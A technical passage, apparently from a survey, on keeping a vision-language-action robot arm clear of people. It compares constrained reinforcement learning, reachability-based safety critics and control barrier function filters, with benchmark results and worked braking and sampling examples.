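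The researchers set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had reached. FLaRe is an earlier method that also fine-tunes SPOC by reinforcement learning, but only for task success. For finding objects this gave a budget of 2.32 violations per episode. With the published step size of 0.035, the update rule raises λ by 0.32 at a time when the cost is 11.6, and lowers it by only 0.02 at a time when the cost is 1.85. This fits the course of the training, in which cost usually fell below the budget within the first million of 15 million steps and success then improved more slowly. The results on houses not used in training, as success rate and violations per episode, were:

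| Task | Imitation only (SPOC) | Reward only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty for violations | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43%, 13.5 | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86%, 10.3 | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 14%, 14.0 | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA had 83.58% fewer violations than FLaRe across the three tasks combined, and it succeeded slightly more often on each. The reduction also held in scenes designed to make the task nearly impossible, where FLaRe averaged 71.7 violations per episode and SafeVLA averaged 2.2.

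The variety of the training scenes mattered. Training in simple one-room scenes without the hazards raised violations from 1.9 to 5.0 and cut success from 87% to 65%. A team that wants a robot to keep away from hands would presumably need to simulate people who reach, lean and withdraw in many different ways.

The results for each event show a weakness of adding all costs together. Corner collisions fell from 7.79 per episode under FLaRe to 0.54, and blind-spot collisions fell from 3.73 to 1.09. But contact with dangerous equipment, the rule most like a keep-out region of the five, rose from 0.020 to 0.065, though this is still below SPOC's 0.218. A single budget limits only the total, so the policy can meet it by avoiding common minor events while a rare serious one becomes more frequent. Distance to people should therefore have its own cost, budget and multiplier.

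There is little evidence from real hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained policy on a two-armed robot for one pick-up task and published videos of the robot avoiding obstacles, but they did not report the number of violations.

### Why a budget is not a hard limit

Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes. In 99 of them the arm never comes within 50 cm of the hand, and in the last it spends 10 time steps inside the limit. The average cost is 10/100 = 0.1, so the policy exactly meets a budget of 0.1, even though the arm spent 0.2 seconds (at 50 steps per second) in a region it must never enter.

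Real policies behave this way too. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) retested SafeVLA on the same benchmark but counted an episode as a success only if it had no violations. On the navigation task, the average cost was 1.82, close to the 1.85 that Zhang and colleagues found, but the success rate was 59% instead of 87%. If the two evaluations are comparable, about a third of the completed tasks included at least one violation.

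The trained policy may also exceed its budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with the same Lagrangian method and a budget of 25 per episode. In the hardest traffic, 39.2% of test episodes exceeded the budget and 31.6% exceeded 100, four times the budget. Those 31.6% alone put the average above 31, so the policy failed even the soft constraint.

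A budget also applies only to the conditions in which the developer measures violations. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of walls, floors and doors, SafeVLA's violations rose from 9.0 to 15.3 per episode on the task of finding and picking up an object, where the budget was about 8.7. SafeVLA's total with the changed colours was still far below FLaRe's with the normal ones.

Setting the budget b to zero doesn't guarantee that the policy will never violate the constraint. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero would mean that violations have probability zero. But a training run can only estimate the average from a finite number of episodes, and a violation can still follow a thousand clean ones. With b = 0 the multiplier can also never fall, since the measured cost is never below budget. Each violation therefore raises the multiplier permanently, which pushes the policy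 towards doing nothing.

A policy can avoid violations by barely moving, as when a robot arm stays in its corner, away from a person's hand. On a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming found that lower safety cost largely reflected less distance travelled, and no policy completed even one stage of the route. A safety cost therefore means little without a success rate, preferably one that counts only tasks completed without a violation.

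*VLSA* (2025), which proposes a runtime filter for VLAs, and *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) both criticise constrained reinforcement learning for not guaranteeing safety. A better optimiser would bring the average cost closer to the budget, but it would not guarantee safety in every run, because the budget limits only the average.

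### Training on the worst future margin

Summing costs also misrepresents danger to the policy. The arm in the earlier example, 55 cm from a resting hand and moving too fast to stop before 45 cm, still has a cost of zero. A useful training signal would mark that state as unsafe because the arm can no longer avoid a violation.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, provides such a signal. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, here the distance to the hand minus 50 cm. The safety value is the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot does its best to avoid a violation:

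V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t).

For the arm at 55 cm, the margin is +5 cm but the value is −5 cm, because even the hardest braking leaves it 5 cm too close. The states with V ≥ 0 make up the safe set. The value also obeys a recursion, a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. In words, the worst future margin is either the present one or the worst one after the best available action, whichever is smaller.

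Classical methods solve this equation on a grid with a known model of the robot, which isn't practical when the state is a camera image. Tayal and Nambi instead train a neural network, the safety critic, to estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. It learns from recorded transitions using a discounted version of the recursion:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] }.

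When γ is below 1, applying this rule repeatedly converges to a single solution, at least when all the values can be stored in a table. The critic trains on stored past experience, so it keeps learning from unsafe events after the policy has made them rare.

Two features of the discounted formula make it weaker than the original definition. First, the term (1 − γ)ℓ(s) makes the value optimistic. If the arm has 30 cm of margin now but the best continuation has a value of −0.2 cm, then with γ = 0.99 the result is 0.01 × 30 − 0.99 × 0.2 = +0.1 cm, and the state wrongly counts as safe. Second, the formula averages over next states (the E term), which is a more serious problem when people are involved. If a hand stays still 99 times in 100, leaving a value of +20 cm, and lunges once, leaving −30 cm, the average is +19.5 cm. The formula therefore uses the worst moment in time but averages over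 human behaviour, whereas classical reachability analysis can assume that the person always makes the worst move.

ShieldVLA uses the critic as a gate during training. If Q for the policy's current action exceeds a small threshold δ, the update uses only the task reward, as though there were no safety rule. Otherwise the update ignores the reward and changes the policy's action in the direction that increases Q:

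loss = ζ × (reward loss) + β(1 − ζ) × (−Q), with ζ = 1 if Q > δ and 0 otherwise.

In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ affects every update, including those for states where the arm is far from the hand, which can make the policy overly cautious everywhere. With the gate, the policy can move fast on the far side of the table. The budget still applies, since β rises and falls with the average cost as λ does, but it affects only the states that the critic rates as unsafe.

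#### Where the margin comes from

The critic needs a margin for every image. Tayal and Nambi assume that exact distances are unavailable, so they use Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, to grade each image. For a wheeled robot, the model rates five things from 0 to 1, such as how close the nearest obstacle looks and whether the robot is heading towards it. A weighted sum of these ratings gives a severity score. Tayal and Nambi then fit a two-parameter curve that converts the score into the odds that the image comes from an unsafe episode, and use the negative logarithm of those odds as the margin.

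Such a margin has no unit of length, and the individual grades are poor. On Safety-CHORES, the benchmark from the SafeVLA study, the scores ranked an image from an unsafe episode as riskier than one from a safe episode only 54.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is partly because the comparison counts every frame of an unsafe episode as unsafe, even the harmless ones. But on the wheeled robot, where true distances were available, the figure for frames shortly before contact was only 51.2%. It rose to 60.8% after a larger model suggested two more questions. Tetteh and Fleming tested CLIP, an older and simpler model, and found that its scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision.

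Developers have little reason to rely on such grades for a keep-out distance. A simulator provides the exact distance between the arm and a simulated hand, so the developer can use it as the margin in training and still give the policy only images. Tayal and Nambi tried true distances in only one environment, a simulated car. Success was 38% and the cost 1.13 with true distances, compared with 32% and 1.30 with the graded images. Grading by a model is more useful for semantic rules, which have no formula.

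#### Results

The researchers tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments, with 200 episodes in each. A success had to be free of violations. The figures are success rate and total cost per episode:

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles (Dubins-VL) | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot (TurtleBot-Nav) | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
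| Household navigation (Safety-CHORES) | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Household fetching (Safety-CHORES) | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder (Franka-Reach) | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA on both measures in every test. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in their results range from 21% to 74% and average 47%. Franka-Reach is the test closest to the block-sorting robot, although its only obstacle is a stationary upright cylinder. Cost on Franka-Reach fell by about three quarters but still exceeded their budget of 2.0, and more than half of the attempts either failed or broke the rule. The wheeled robot also exceeded its budget, with a cost of 6.9 against 3.0. The critic and the gate operate only during training, so the trained robot runs without a filter.

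Two further experiments test parts of the method separately. In one, the researchers replaced the graded margins with a binary signal, +1 when safe and −5 on collision, and left the rest unchanged. On Franka-Reach, this lowered the cost from 3.5 to 1.2 but also lowered success from 45% to 25%. Both also fell for the wheeled robot. In household fetching, the binary signal raised both success, from 49% to 60%, and cost. Graded margins therefore don't always make a policy safer. They seem to help mainly by indicating how much room the robot has left, so that the policy keeps attempting tasks near an obstacle.

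The other experiment kept the critic but used it as a penalty in every state instead of as a gate. The researchers ran this only on the wheeled robot, where success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. On this evidence, the gate mostly helps the robot complete the task, and the safety gain over SafeVLA comes largely from the critic.

Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours and lighting of three environments after training, with these costs per episode:

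| Condition | Wheeled robot: SafeVLA | Wheeled robot: ShieldVLA | Navigation: SafeVLA | Navigation: ShieldVLA | Fetching: SafeVLA | Fetching: ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 14.6 | 6.9 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| New colours | 22.6 | 7.8 | 3.42 | 1.17 | 15.1 | 6.20 |
| New lighting | 22.7 | 5.7 | 2.33 | 0.91 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
| Both | 22.7 | 10.7 | 3.27 | 0.77 | 12.66 | 7.18 |

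ShieldVLA held up better throughout, and its cost in household navigation even fell. The researchers attribute this to the critic becoming more cautious when images look unfamiliar, which makes the gate switch to recovery earlier. But neither the critic nor the gate was running during the test, so any extra caution must already be in the policy itself. The test was also mild, since shapes and positions didn't change. Recolouring a known obstacle is a much smaller change than introducing a forearm to a policy that has only seen cylinders.

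### Rehearsing collisions in a video model

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both learn by making mistakes, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. However, a simulator never exactly matches the real table. *SafeDojo* replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts video, so the arm can still collide without doing damage. Given the current image and a chunk of eight actions, the world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy continues from the last one.

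For each starting image, the policy proposes 16 trajectories. One network scores the predicted frames for task progress, which serves as the reward, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step from the world model's internal state and the proposed actions. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a dangerous moment counts for more than it would in an average over the whole trajectory. The method compares each trajectory with the other 15 from the same start and raises the probability of those with above-average reward and below-average cost, weighting cost against reward with a multiplier that follows the Lagrangian rule.

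Training still requires examples of collisions. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained the world model and the two graders on 1,500 recorded trajectories, half of them with collisions. All the trajectories with collisions came from simulation, and the adaptation to a real arm used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

They compared the result with OpenVLA-OFT trained on clean demonstrations and with their own version of SafeVLA on the same model. The simulated tests come from SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that *VLSA* introduced. All figures are percentages of episodes, and the last column is from a real Franka arm with a box in its path:

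| Training | Task completed | Completed without contact | No contact, completed or not | Completed without contact, new obstacle positions | Completed without contact, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 43.4 | 10 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 36 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 70 |

SafeDojo outperforms SafeVLA in simulation almost entirely because it completes more tasks. The two methods have nearly the same share of episodes without contact, and their rates of safe success are about equal when obstacles are in new positions. Results on the real arm were similar. In 50 trials, ten for each of five tasks, SafeDojo completed 38 and touched the box in three of those, while SafeVLA completed 20 and touched the box in two of those. SafeDojo was clearly the more useful policy, but both touched the box in a similar share of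 their successful trials.

The predicted cost can't replace a safety test. It was 0.101 at the end of training, below the budget of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* warns that this does not establish that the robot meets the constraint in deployment. Errors in predicted video accumulate from one chunk to the next, and the contact labels are binary, so they don't record distance. To teach a 50 cm limit, a developer would have to relabel the data by distance. The world model would also need to predict how people move, which is much harder than predicting a stationary box.

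### What training does for a filter

The same simulated tests included a filter based on a control barrier function, added to the policy trained on clean demonstrations. The filtered policy avoided contact in 81.5% of episodes, more than any of the trained policies, but completed the task safely in only 28.5%. If the filter constantly changes the policy's actions, the policy has little chance to finish the task. Training can therefore help by reducing the number of actions the filter has to change.

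Thumm and colleagues measured this with a simulated person, which none of the VLA studies above included. Their robot arm had to reach a target near someone whose movements came from recordings, while a reachability shield checked each movement and stopped the arm when necessary. The shield intervened in up to 7.5% of steps early in training. After training, it still intervened in 2.5%, or ten times in a 400-step episode. Adding a module that checked each action in advance and replaced it if it was likely to trigger a stop reduced the rate to about 0.25%. The policy was a small network that received the distance to the person's head as a number, so a VLA working from images may do worse.

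The researchers also tried the Lagrangian method, treating each intervention as a cost. Near the simulated person, it failed to produce a policy that both performed well and needed few interventions, even after an extensive search for good settings. A fixed penalty was also hard to tune in a simpler task with a small mobile robot, where 0.01 per intervention had no effect and 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions but do worse at the task.

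A team that plans to use a filter has to decide whether to use it during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes three options. The team can add the filter only at deployment, which is simple but may leave the policy proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. It can filter actions during training, which makes exploration safer but may teach the policy to rely on the filter. Or it can filter actions during training and also give the policy a signal about how much the filter changed each one, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. When the filter changes an action, training must attribute the outcome to the action the robot executed. Otherwise, if the filter replaces a lunge towards the hand with a safe movement, the lunge is credited with the safe movement's outcome.

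*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) combines filtering during training with a reward for respecting the barrier. A humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no filter running. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to respect a constraint, which would be a reason to use the method for a robot near people. The result covers only the obstacles and stairs in the experiment, so it doesn't justify running such a robot without the filter.

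## Filtering actions with a control barrier function

A runtime filter can rule out breaches of the 50 cm limit, but only while its assumptions hold. Many filters that researchers have attached to VLAs use a control barrier function (CBF) to cap the rate at which the arm may reduce its clearance. If the policy's action would exceed that rate, the filter substitutes the nearest action that would not.

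### The rule and the quadratic program

Let h again be the distance between the arm and the hand minus 50 cm, and let ḣ be its rate of change, which is negative while the arm approaches. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if an arm that starts in it always stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that the set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on its boundary.

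That theorem restricts the arm only at the boundary, so an arm could rush at the hand and then have to stop dead at 50 cm. Some later methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which means the arm can never come closer to the hand than it already is. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a rule between these extremes:

ḣ ≥ −αh

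Here α is a positive constant with units of 1/s. The general version allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of αh. With α = 10 per second, the arm may approach the keep-out zone at up to 0.5 m/s when h is 5 cm, up to 0.1 m/s when h is 1 cm, and not at all when h is zero. If it always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the clearance follows h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). Starting from 5 cm, the clearance falls to 1.8 cm after 0.1 s and to 0.3 mm after 0.5 s, but never reaches zero.

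To apply the rule, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. If u_nom is the velocity that the nominal action would give the arm, the filter looks for the velocity u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −αh,

where ∇h · u is the rate at which the velocity u changes the clearance from a stationary hand. Suppose h is 1 cm and the policy wants to move the nearest part of the arm at 0.4 m/s towards the hand and 0.2 m/s sideways. The rule permits only 0.1 m/s towards the hand, so the filter takes 0.3 m/s off that component and leaves the sideways motion alone. At 4 cm or more it would change nothing. With a single constraint the solution is a short formula, so the calculation takes almost no time.

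The rule also covers an arm that is already too close. If a hand appears 45 cm from the arm, h is −5 cm, and the arm must retreat at 0.5 m/s or more. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues show that a controller obeying the rule drives the system back towards the safe set after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

### Where the simple rule fails

The proof assumes that the arm instantly reaches the velocity set by the filter, but a real arm takes time to brake. At the deceleration of 2.5 m/s² used in the earlier examples, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 20 cm to stop. The rule permits that speed at a clearance of 10 cm, so the arm would end up 10 cm inside the keep-out region.

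| Clearance h | Closing speed the rule permits (α = 10 per second) | Highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 10 cm | 1.0 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

The rule is too lenient above 5 cm and too strict below it. An arm that follows it exactly must decelerate at αv, which is 10 m/s² at 1 m/s, four times this arm's maximum. One remedy is to choose α no larger than the braking rate divided by the top speed, here 2.5 per second. The arm can then always follow the rule, but at 10 cm it may approach at only 0.25 m/s, about a third of the speed its brakes would allow.

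The hand's movement causes a second failure. Suppose the filter runs 20 times a second and finds a clearance of 5 cm. A hand reaching forward at 1.6 m/s covers 8 cm before the next check, so it breaches the limit even if the arm is still. The constraint in the quadratic program included only the arm's velocity, so it didn't account for the hand's.

### Barriers that account for braking, sampling and people

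The braking problem disappears if the barrier already includes the stopping distance:

h_b = d − 50 cm − v²/(2a)

At 10 cm of clearance, h_b is zero at 0.71 m/s, the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in that distance. Ames and colleagues used a barrier of this form in 2016 to keep a simulated car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane. Their barrier was the remaining room minus the distance the car needed to stop moving sideways.

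They also encountered the braking problem in simulated cruise control. Their first barrier kept the required gap to the car ahead, but the program's acceleration and braking commands exceeded typical comfort limits. They revised the barrier to account for both cars' limits, including how hard the car ahead could brake. A robot designer needs a similar limit for the movement of a nearby person, who takes the place of the car ahead.

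The 2019 survey generalises the idea to an evasive manoeuvre chosen by the designer, such as braking as hard as possible. The barrier is the smallest clearance along the motion predicted from the present state under that manoeuvre. This resembles the safety value that ShieldVLA's critic learns, except that the safety value assumes the best possible manoeuvre rather than a fixed one. The barrier may therefore reject some states from which a better manoeuvre would have kept the robot safe. Under mild conditions, however, the chosen manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier rule, so the program has a solution at every state in the safe set.

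Another approach is the exponential barrier, for robots whose commands set acceleration. It replaces the rule with

ḧ ≥ −k₁h − k₂ḣ,

where ḧ is the rate of change of ḣ, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that the designer must match to the starting state. This puts velocity into the condition, but it doesn't respect the brakes by itself. With k₁ = 100 and k₂ = 20, an arm closing at 1 m/s with 10 cm to go would again have to decelerate at 10 m/s². In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the design of such barriers under input limits an open question.

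#### Checking only at intervals

The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter computes a command and holds it until the next step. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that satisfying the condition only at the sampled moments does not guarantee safety. A 50 ms step is safe next to a stationary hand because the arm covers at most half the remaining clearance (10 × 0.05) before the next check. If the filter ran only once per VLA call, every 177 ms, an arm with 5 cm of clearance could travel almost 9 cm before the next check.

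The usual fix is to tighten the condition by a margin. In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), the required margin is proportional to the sampling period. If the arm and the hand move toward each other at 1 m/s and 1.6 m/s, the clearance shrinks by 13 cm in 50 ms but by only 5 mm in 2 ms, so a faster filter leaves the arm much more room to work. Larger margins also require larger corrections from the motors. For barriers that rely on a backup manoeuvre, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) recalculates the safe set assuming that the backup controller also updates only at intervals.

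A designer can instead accept a small overshoot. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough. For a 50 cm rule, the designer would set the filter's boundary somewhat farther out, so that the enlarged set still keeps the robot at least 50 cm away.

#### Including the person's motion

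To account for a moving hand, the filter adds the rate at which the hand alone changes the clearance:

∇h · u + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) enforces a condition of this kind on a real Franka arm that runs a VLA while people interfere and obstacles enter its workspace. The guarantee holds only if the arm follows the commanded velocity closely enough and the perception system never underestimates the obstacles.

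The extra term helps only if the arm has time to respond. With h at 5 cm and a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s, the condition requires the arm to retreat at 1.1 m/s. Starting from rest and accelerating at 2.5 m/s², the arm needs 0.44 s to reach that speed. By then the hand has moved 70 cm and the arm 24 cm, so the gap has shrunk from 55 cm to 9 cm. A barrier near people therefore has to react while the person is still far away. It must account for the full distance the person could cover toward the arm while the arm stops, as the protective separation distance does.

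### AEGIS, a barrier around a VLA

AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* proposes, applies the simple form of the rule to an existing VLA without retraining it. It protects objects, so it must first find them. GLM-4.5V, a general vision-language model, identifies the single most critical obstacle from the instruction and camera image, for example "red milk carton". GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts free-text descriptions, then draws boxes around possible matches, and AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.

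Depth cameras in front of and behind the scene convert the pixels in that box into three-dimensional points. AEGIS removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre as probable errors, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the cluster. A second ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper.

To measure the gap, the filter places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, on the side facing the obstacle. The barrier h is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they can't touch. A badly placed plane makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the filter also shifts the plane to make h as large as possible.

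The quadratic program runs 20 times a second with α = 10 and takes 0.356 ms, about 1/47 of the time the VLA needs. AEGIS assumes that a full command along one axis moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s. At that speed, the filter doesn't change the command until the gripper is within 2 cm of the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is 2 cm too small, the gripper can therefore reach the obstacle before the filter acts.

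*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The theorem assumes that AEGIS achieves this by identifying the right obstacle, filtering the points precisely and representing the obstacle completely.

#### SafeLIBERO results

The same researchers built the SafeLIBERO benchmark from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which obstacles rarely block the arm. They added everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of the tasks, either near the target or across the arm's path, which gives 32 scenes. Each scene has 50 episodes with varied object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The base policy was π0.5, an earlier model from the company behind π0.7.

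One version of the test let the gripper move but not turn, and the other allowed full motion. According to the *VLSA* project page, most tasks involve grasping from above, so the first version focuses on avoiding collisions by controlling the gripper's position.

| Motion allowed | Collision-free, policy alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task completed, policy alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
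|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

This is a large improvement for a filter that requires no training. Task completion rose too, partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. But a completed task could still include a collision. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reran AEGIS with full motion. AEGIS completed the task safely in 51% of episodes, and in another 11% it completed the task after disturbing an object.

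The averages also hide wide differences between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists translation-only results for each scene. AEGIS avoided every collision in several scenes, but in the worst scene only 32% of episodes were collision-free. The AEGIS researchers also tested two tasks on a real Franka arm, with two obstacle layouts each, and published the results as video without collision counts.

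#### Why it still collides

With AEGIS running, more than 350 of the 1,600 translation-only episodes still included a collision, and almost 500 did with full motion. These collisions are consistent with the theorem because the episodes often fell outside its assumptions. *VLSA* attributes the collisions mainly to perception errors: AEGIS picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it, or removed so many points that the ellipsoid came out too small. The last error follows from the design, because discarding the farthest 20% of points can remove the neck of a bottle or the corner of a box along with erroneous points, leaving an ellipsoid that doesn't enclose the whole object.

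Tests with better information about the obstacles suggest that perception is only part of the explanation. *Your Model Already Knows* compares its own filter with a simplified version of AEGIS that took the obstacle's outline directly from the simulator. Averaged over the scenes with stationary obstacles, about 21% of episodes with this version still had a collision. English and colleagues gave their method the obstacles' true positions and applied the barrier condition to the whole action chunk, and 17% of episodes still had a collision. In the rerun by Zhen and colleagues, the simulator told AEGIS which object was the obstacle, so it could not misidentify the obstacle, and 70.9% of episodes were safe.

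Much of the remaining problem comes from objects and parts of the robot that the barrier doesn't cover. AEGIS guards against only one obstacle, but the rerun counted an episode as unsafe if any object the robot didn't need to touch moved by more than 1 cm. Zhen and colleagues first used a better detector, which raised the share of safe episodes only to 72.9%. Extending the barrier to every object the robot didn't need to touch raised it to 82.8%. Their full system, which also guards the rest of the arm and whatever it holds, reached 97.4%.

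The model of the arm may also matter. AEGIS assumes that a full rotation command turns the gripper at 0.2 radians per second, whereas the settings in *WBAG* imply about 1.4 for the same benchmark. If the higher figure is more accurate, AEGIS badly underestimates how fast the gripper can swing into an obstacle, which would be consistent with its lower score with full motion. Neither study tested this.

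A person who moves would violate another of the assumptions, because AEGIS fits the obstacle's ellipsoid only once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* tested moving obstacles, and its simplified version of AEGIS collided in 50 to 90% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. A designer who reads "theoretical guarantee" in such a paper should therefore list the theorem's assumptions and identify which ones the robot can check while it runs. AEGIS, for example, can check that h is positive but not that the ellipsoid contains the milk carton.

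### The separation rule as a barrier

Parma and colleagues designed their barrier for people from the start. For each pair of points, one on the arm and one on the body, their controller predicts how the distance would change if the arm had to stop now. It assumes that the arm goes through the reaction and braking phases of the separation formula while the person keeps their present acceleration. Within each phase both speeds then change at constant rates. The distance can therefore be smallest only at the beginning or end of a phase, or when the two speeds are equal, and the controller can calculate the minimum d_min directly. The barrier is

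h = d_min − C,

where C is the 25 cm margin.

If the person walks at a steady 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, h reaches zero at 1.48 m, the same distance as in the standard's formula. If the person is slowing down at 2 m/s², they cover only 58 cm during the stop instead of 88 cm, so h is still 30 cm at 1.48 m and the arm can continue. If the person is speeding up at the same rate, h is −30 cm at that distance, so the arm should have slowed down earlier.

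The barrier rule becomes one constraint on the joint accelerations for each pair of points. The researchers tested it in two controllers on a ceiling-mounted UR10e doing pick-and-place work. No VLA was involved, and the nominal motion was a fixed, planned path. The first controller tracks the path as closely as the constraints permit and may leave it to avoid the person. The second can also slow down along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray. They compared both with the standard speed limit, in simulation with recorded human movement and on the real arm:

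| Controller | Laps in 15,000 s (simulated) | Waypoints reached (simulated) | Mean path error, simulated | Mean path error, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% | stays on the path | stays on the path |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Barrier, with slowing and a path limit | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm | 1.1 cm |

The number of laps overstates the first barrier controller's performance, because it missed more than a third of its waypoints. If we count only the waypoints each controller reached, the first completed the equivalent of about 625 full laps and the second about 733. The first also swung into the operator's workspace while dodging, which is a serious drawback near people.

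The path limit may have contributed little to the results. The published settings allow the first two joints to deviate by 4.43 radians, about 70% of a full turn, and the others by even more. Unless the unit is a misprint, the ability to slow down and the penalty on path error probably contributed most.

On the real arm, with live body tracking, the barrier h sometimes became negative while the gripper was still moving towards the person. This happened when someone approached quickly and h fell faster than the controller had predicted. The arm braked and then often backed away, but it couldn't reverse at once because its acceleration was limited. Parma and colleagues plot these intervals but don't count them, and they suggest a larger margin C. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method saves working time than that it is safe.

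### When the program has no solution

A quadratic program is infeasible when no action satisfies all its constraints. This can happen because the motors are too weak, as with the hand that approached at 1.6 m/s, or because the constraints conflict. Suppose one hand is 45 cm to the gripper's left and another is 45 cm to its right. With α = 10, the rule requires the gripper to move away from each hand at at least 0.5 m/s, which is impossible.

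Some programs also include the task as a constraint, for example that the arm must approach its target at a given rate. Ames and colleagues soften this constraint with a slack variable, a penalized amount by which the program may violate it, and keep the safety constraint hard. This resolves conflicts between safety and the task, but not between two safety constraints or between a safety constraint and the motors' limits.

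Zhen and colleagues instead put the slack on the safety constraint:

ḣ ≥ −αh − δ, with δ ≥ 0 and a penalty of 10,000 × δ² in the objective.

If the arm's speed limits are compatible with each other, this program always has a solution, and the large penalty keeps violations small when a safe action exists. But because the penalty is squared, it is almost zero for a very small δ, so the program takes a little slack whenever the safety constraint forces it to change the action. Near a person, the designer would have to add margin to cover that slack. When no safe action exists, the filter outputs a compromise that may still move the arm towards the hand. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes no slack and exact distances, while the working filter allows slack and uses approximate distances.

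When the program is infeasible, Parma and colleagues' path-limited controller brakes at full strength and stops its progress along the path. If the emergency stop carries a joint beyond its permitted deviation, the controller raises that limit to the current error. The raised limit can then only decrease until the arm is back within the normal limit.

Braking suits their barrier well because the barrier already assumes the robot will brake. As long as the person moves as predicted, braking in time preserves the margin, so infeasibility mostly means that the person has done something unexpected or that the path limit conflicts with the barrier. Braking is also easier to test than a compromise that depends on penalty weights. For the block-sorting robot, braking is clearly better than slack, and better than executing the policy's original action, which is what Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter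 does.

The solver can also fail to find a solution in time even though one exists. Parma and colleagues' solver missed its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about 30 cycles in a run of 15,000 s. After a miss, the controller repeats its previous command. One repeat matters little, since an arm and a person approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s get only 5 mm closer in 2 ms. If the solver fails 50 times in a row, they get 26 cm closer, which is more than the margin. A separate timer should therefore trigger the brakes after a few consecutive misses.

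## Locating people and covering the whole arm

Every barrier in the previous section depends on a distance, which the filter calculates from an estimate of the hand's position and a model of the arm's shape. Extra margin covers some errors in the estimate and the model, but others need a different remedy.

### Turning perception errors into margin

Suppose a depth camera watches the block-sorting table. With illustrative values, the errors cost:

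| Error | Example | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|---|
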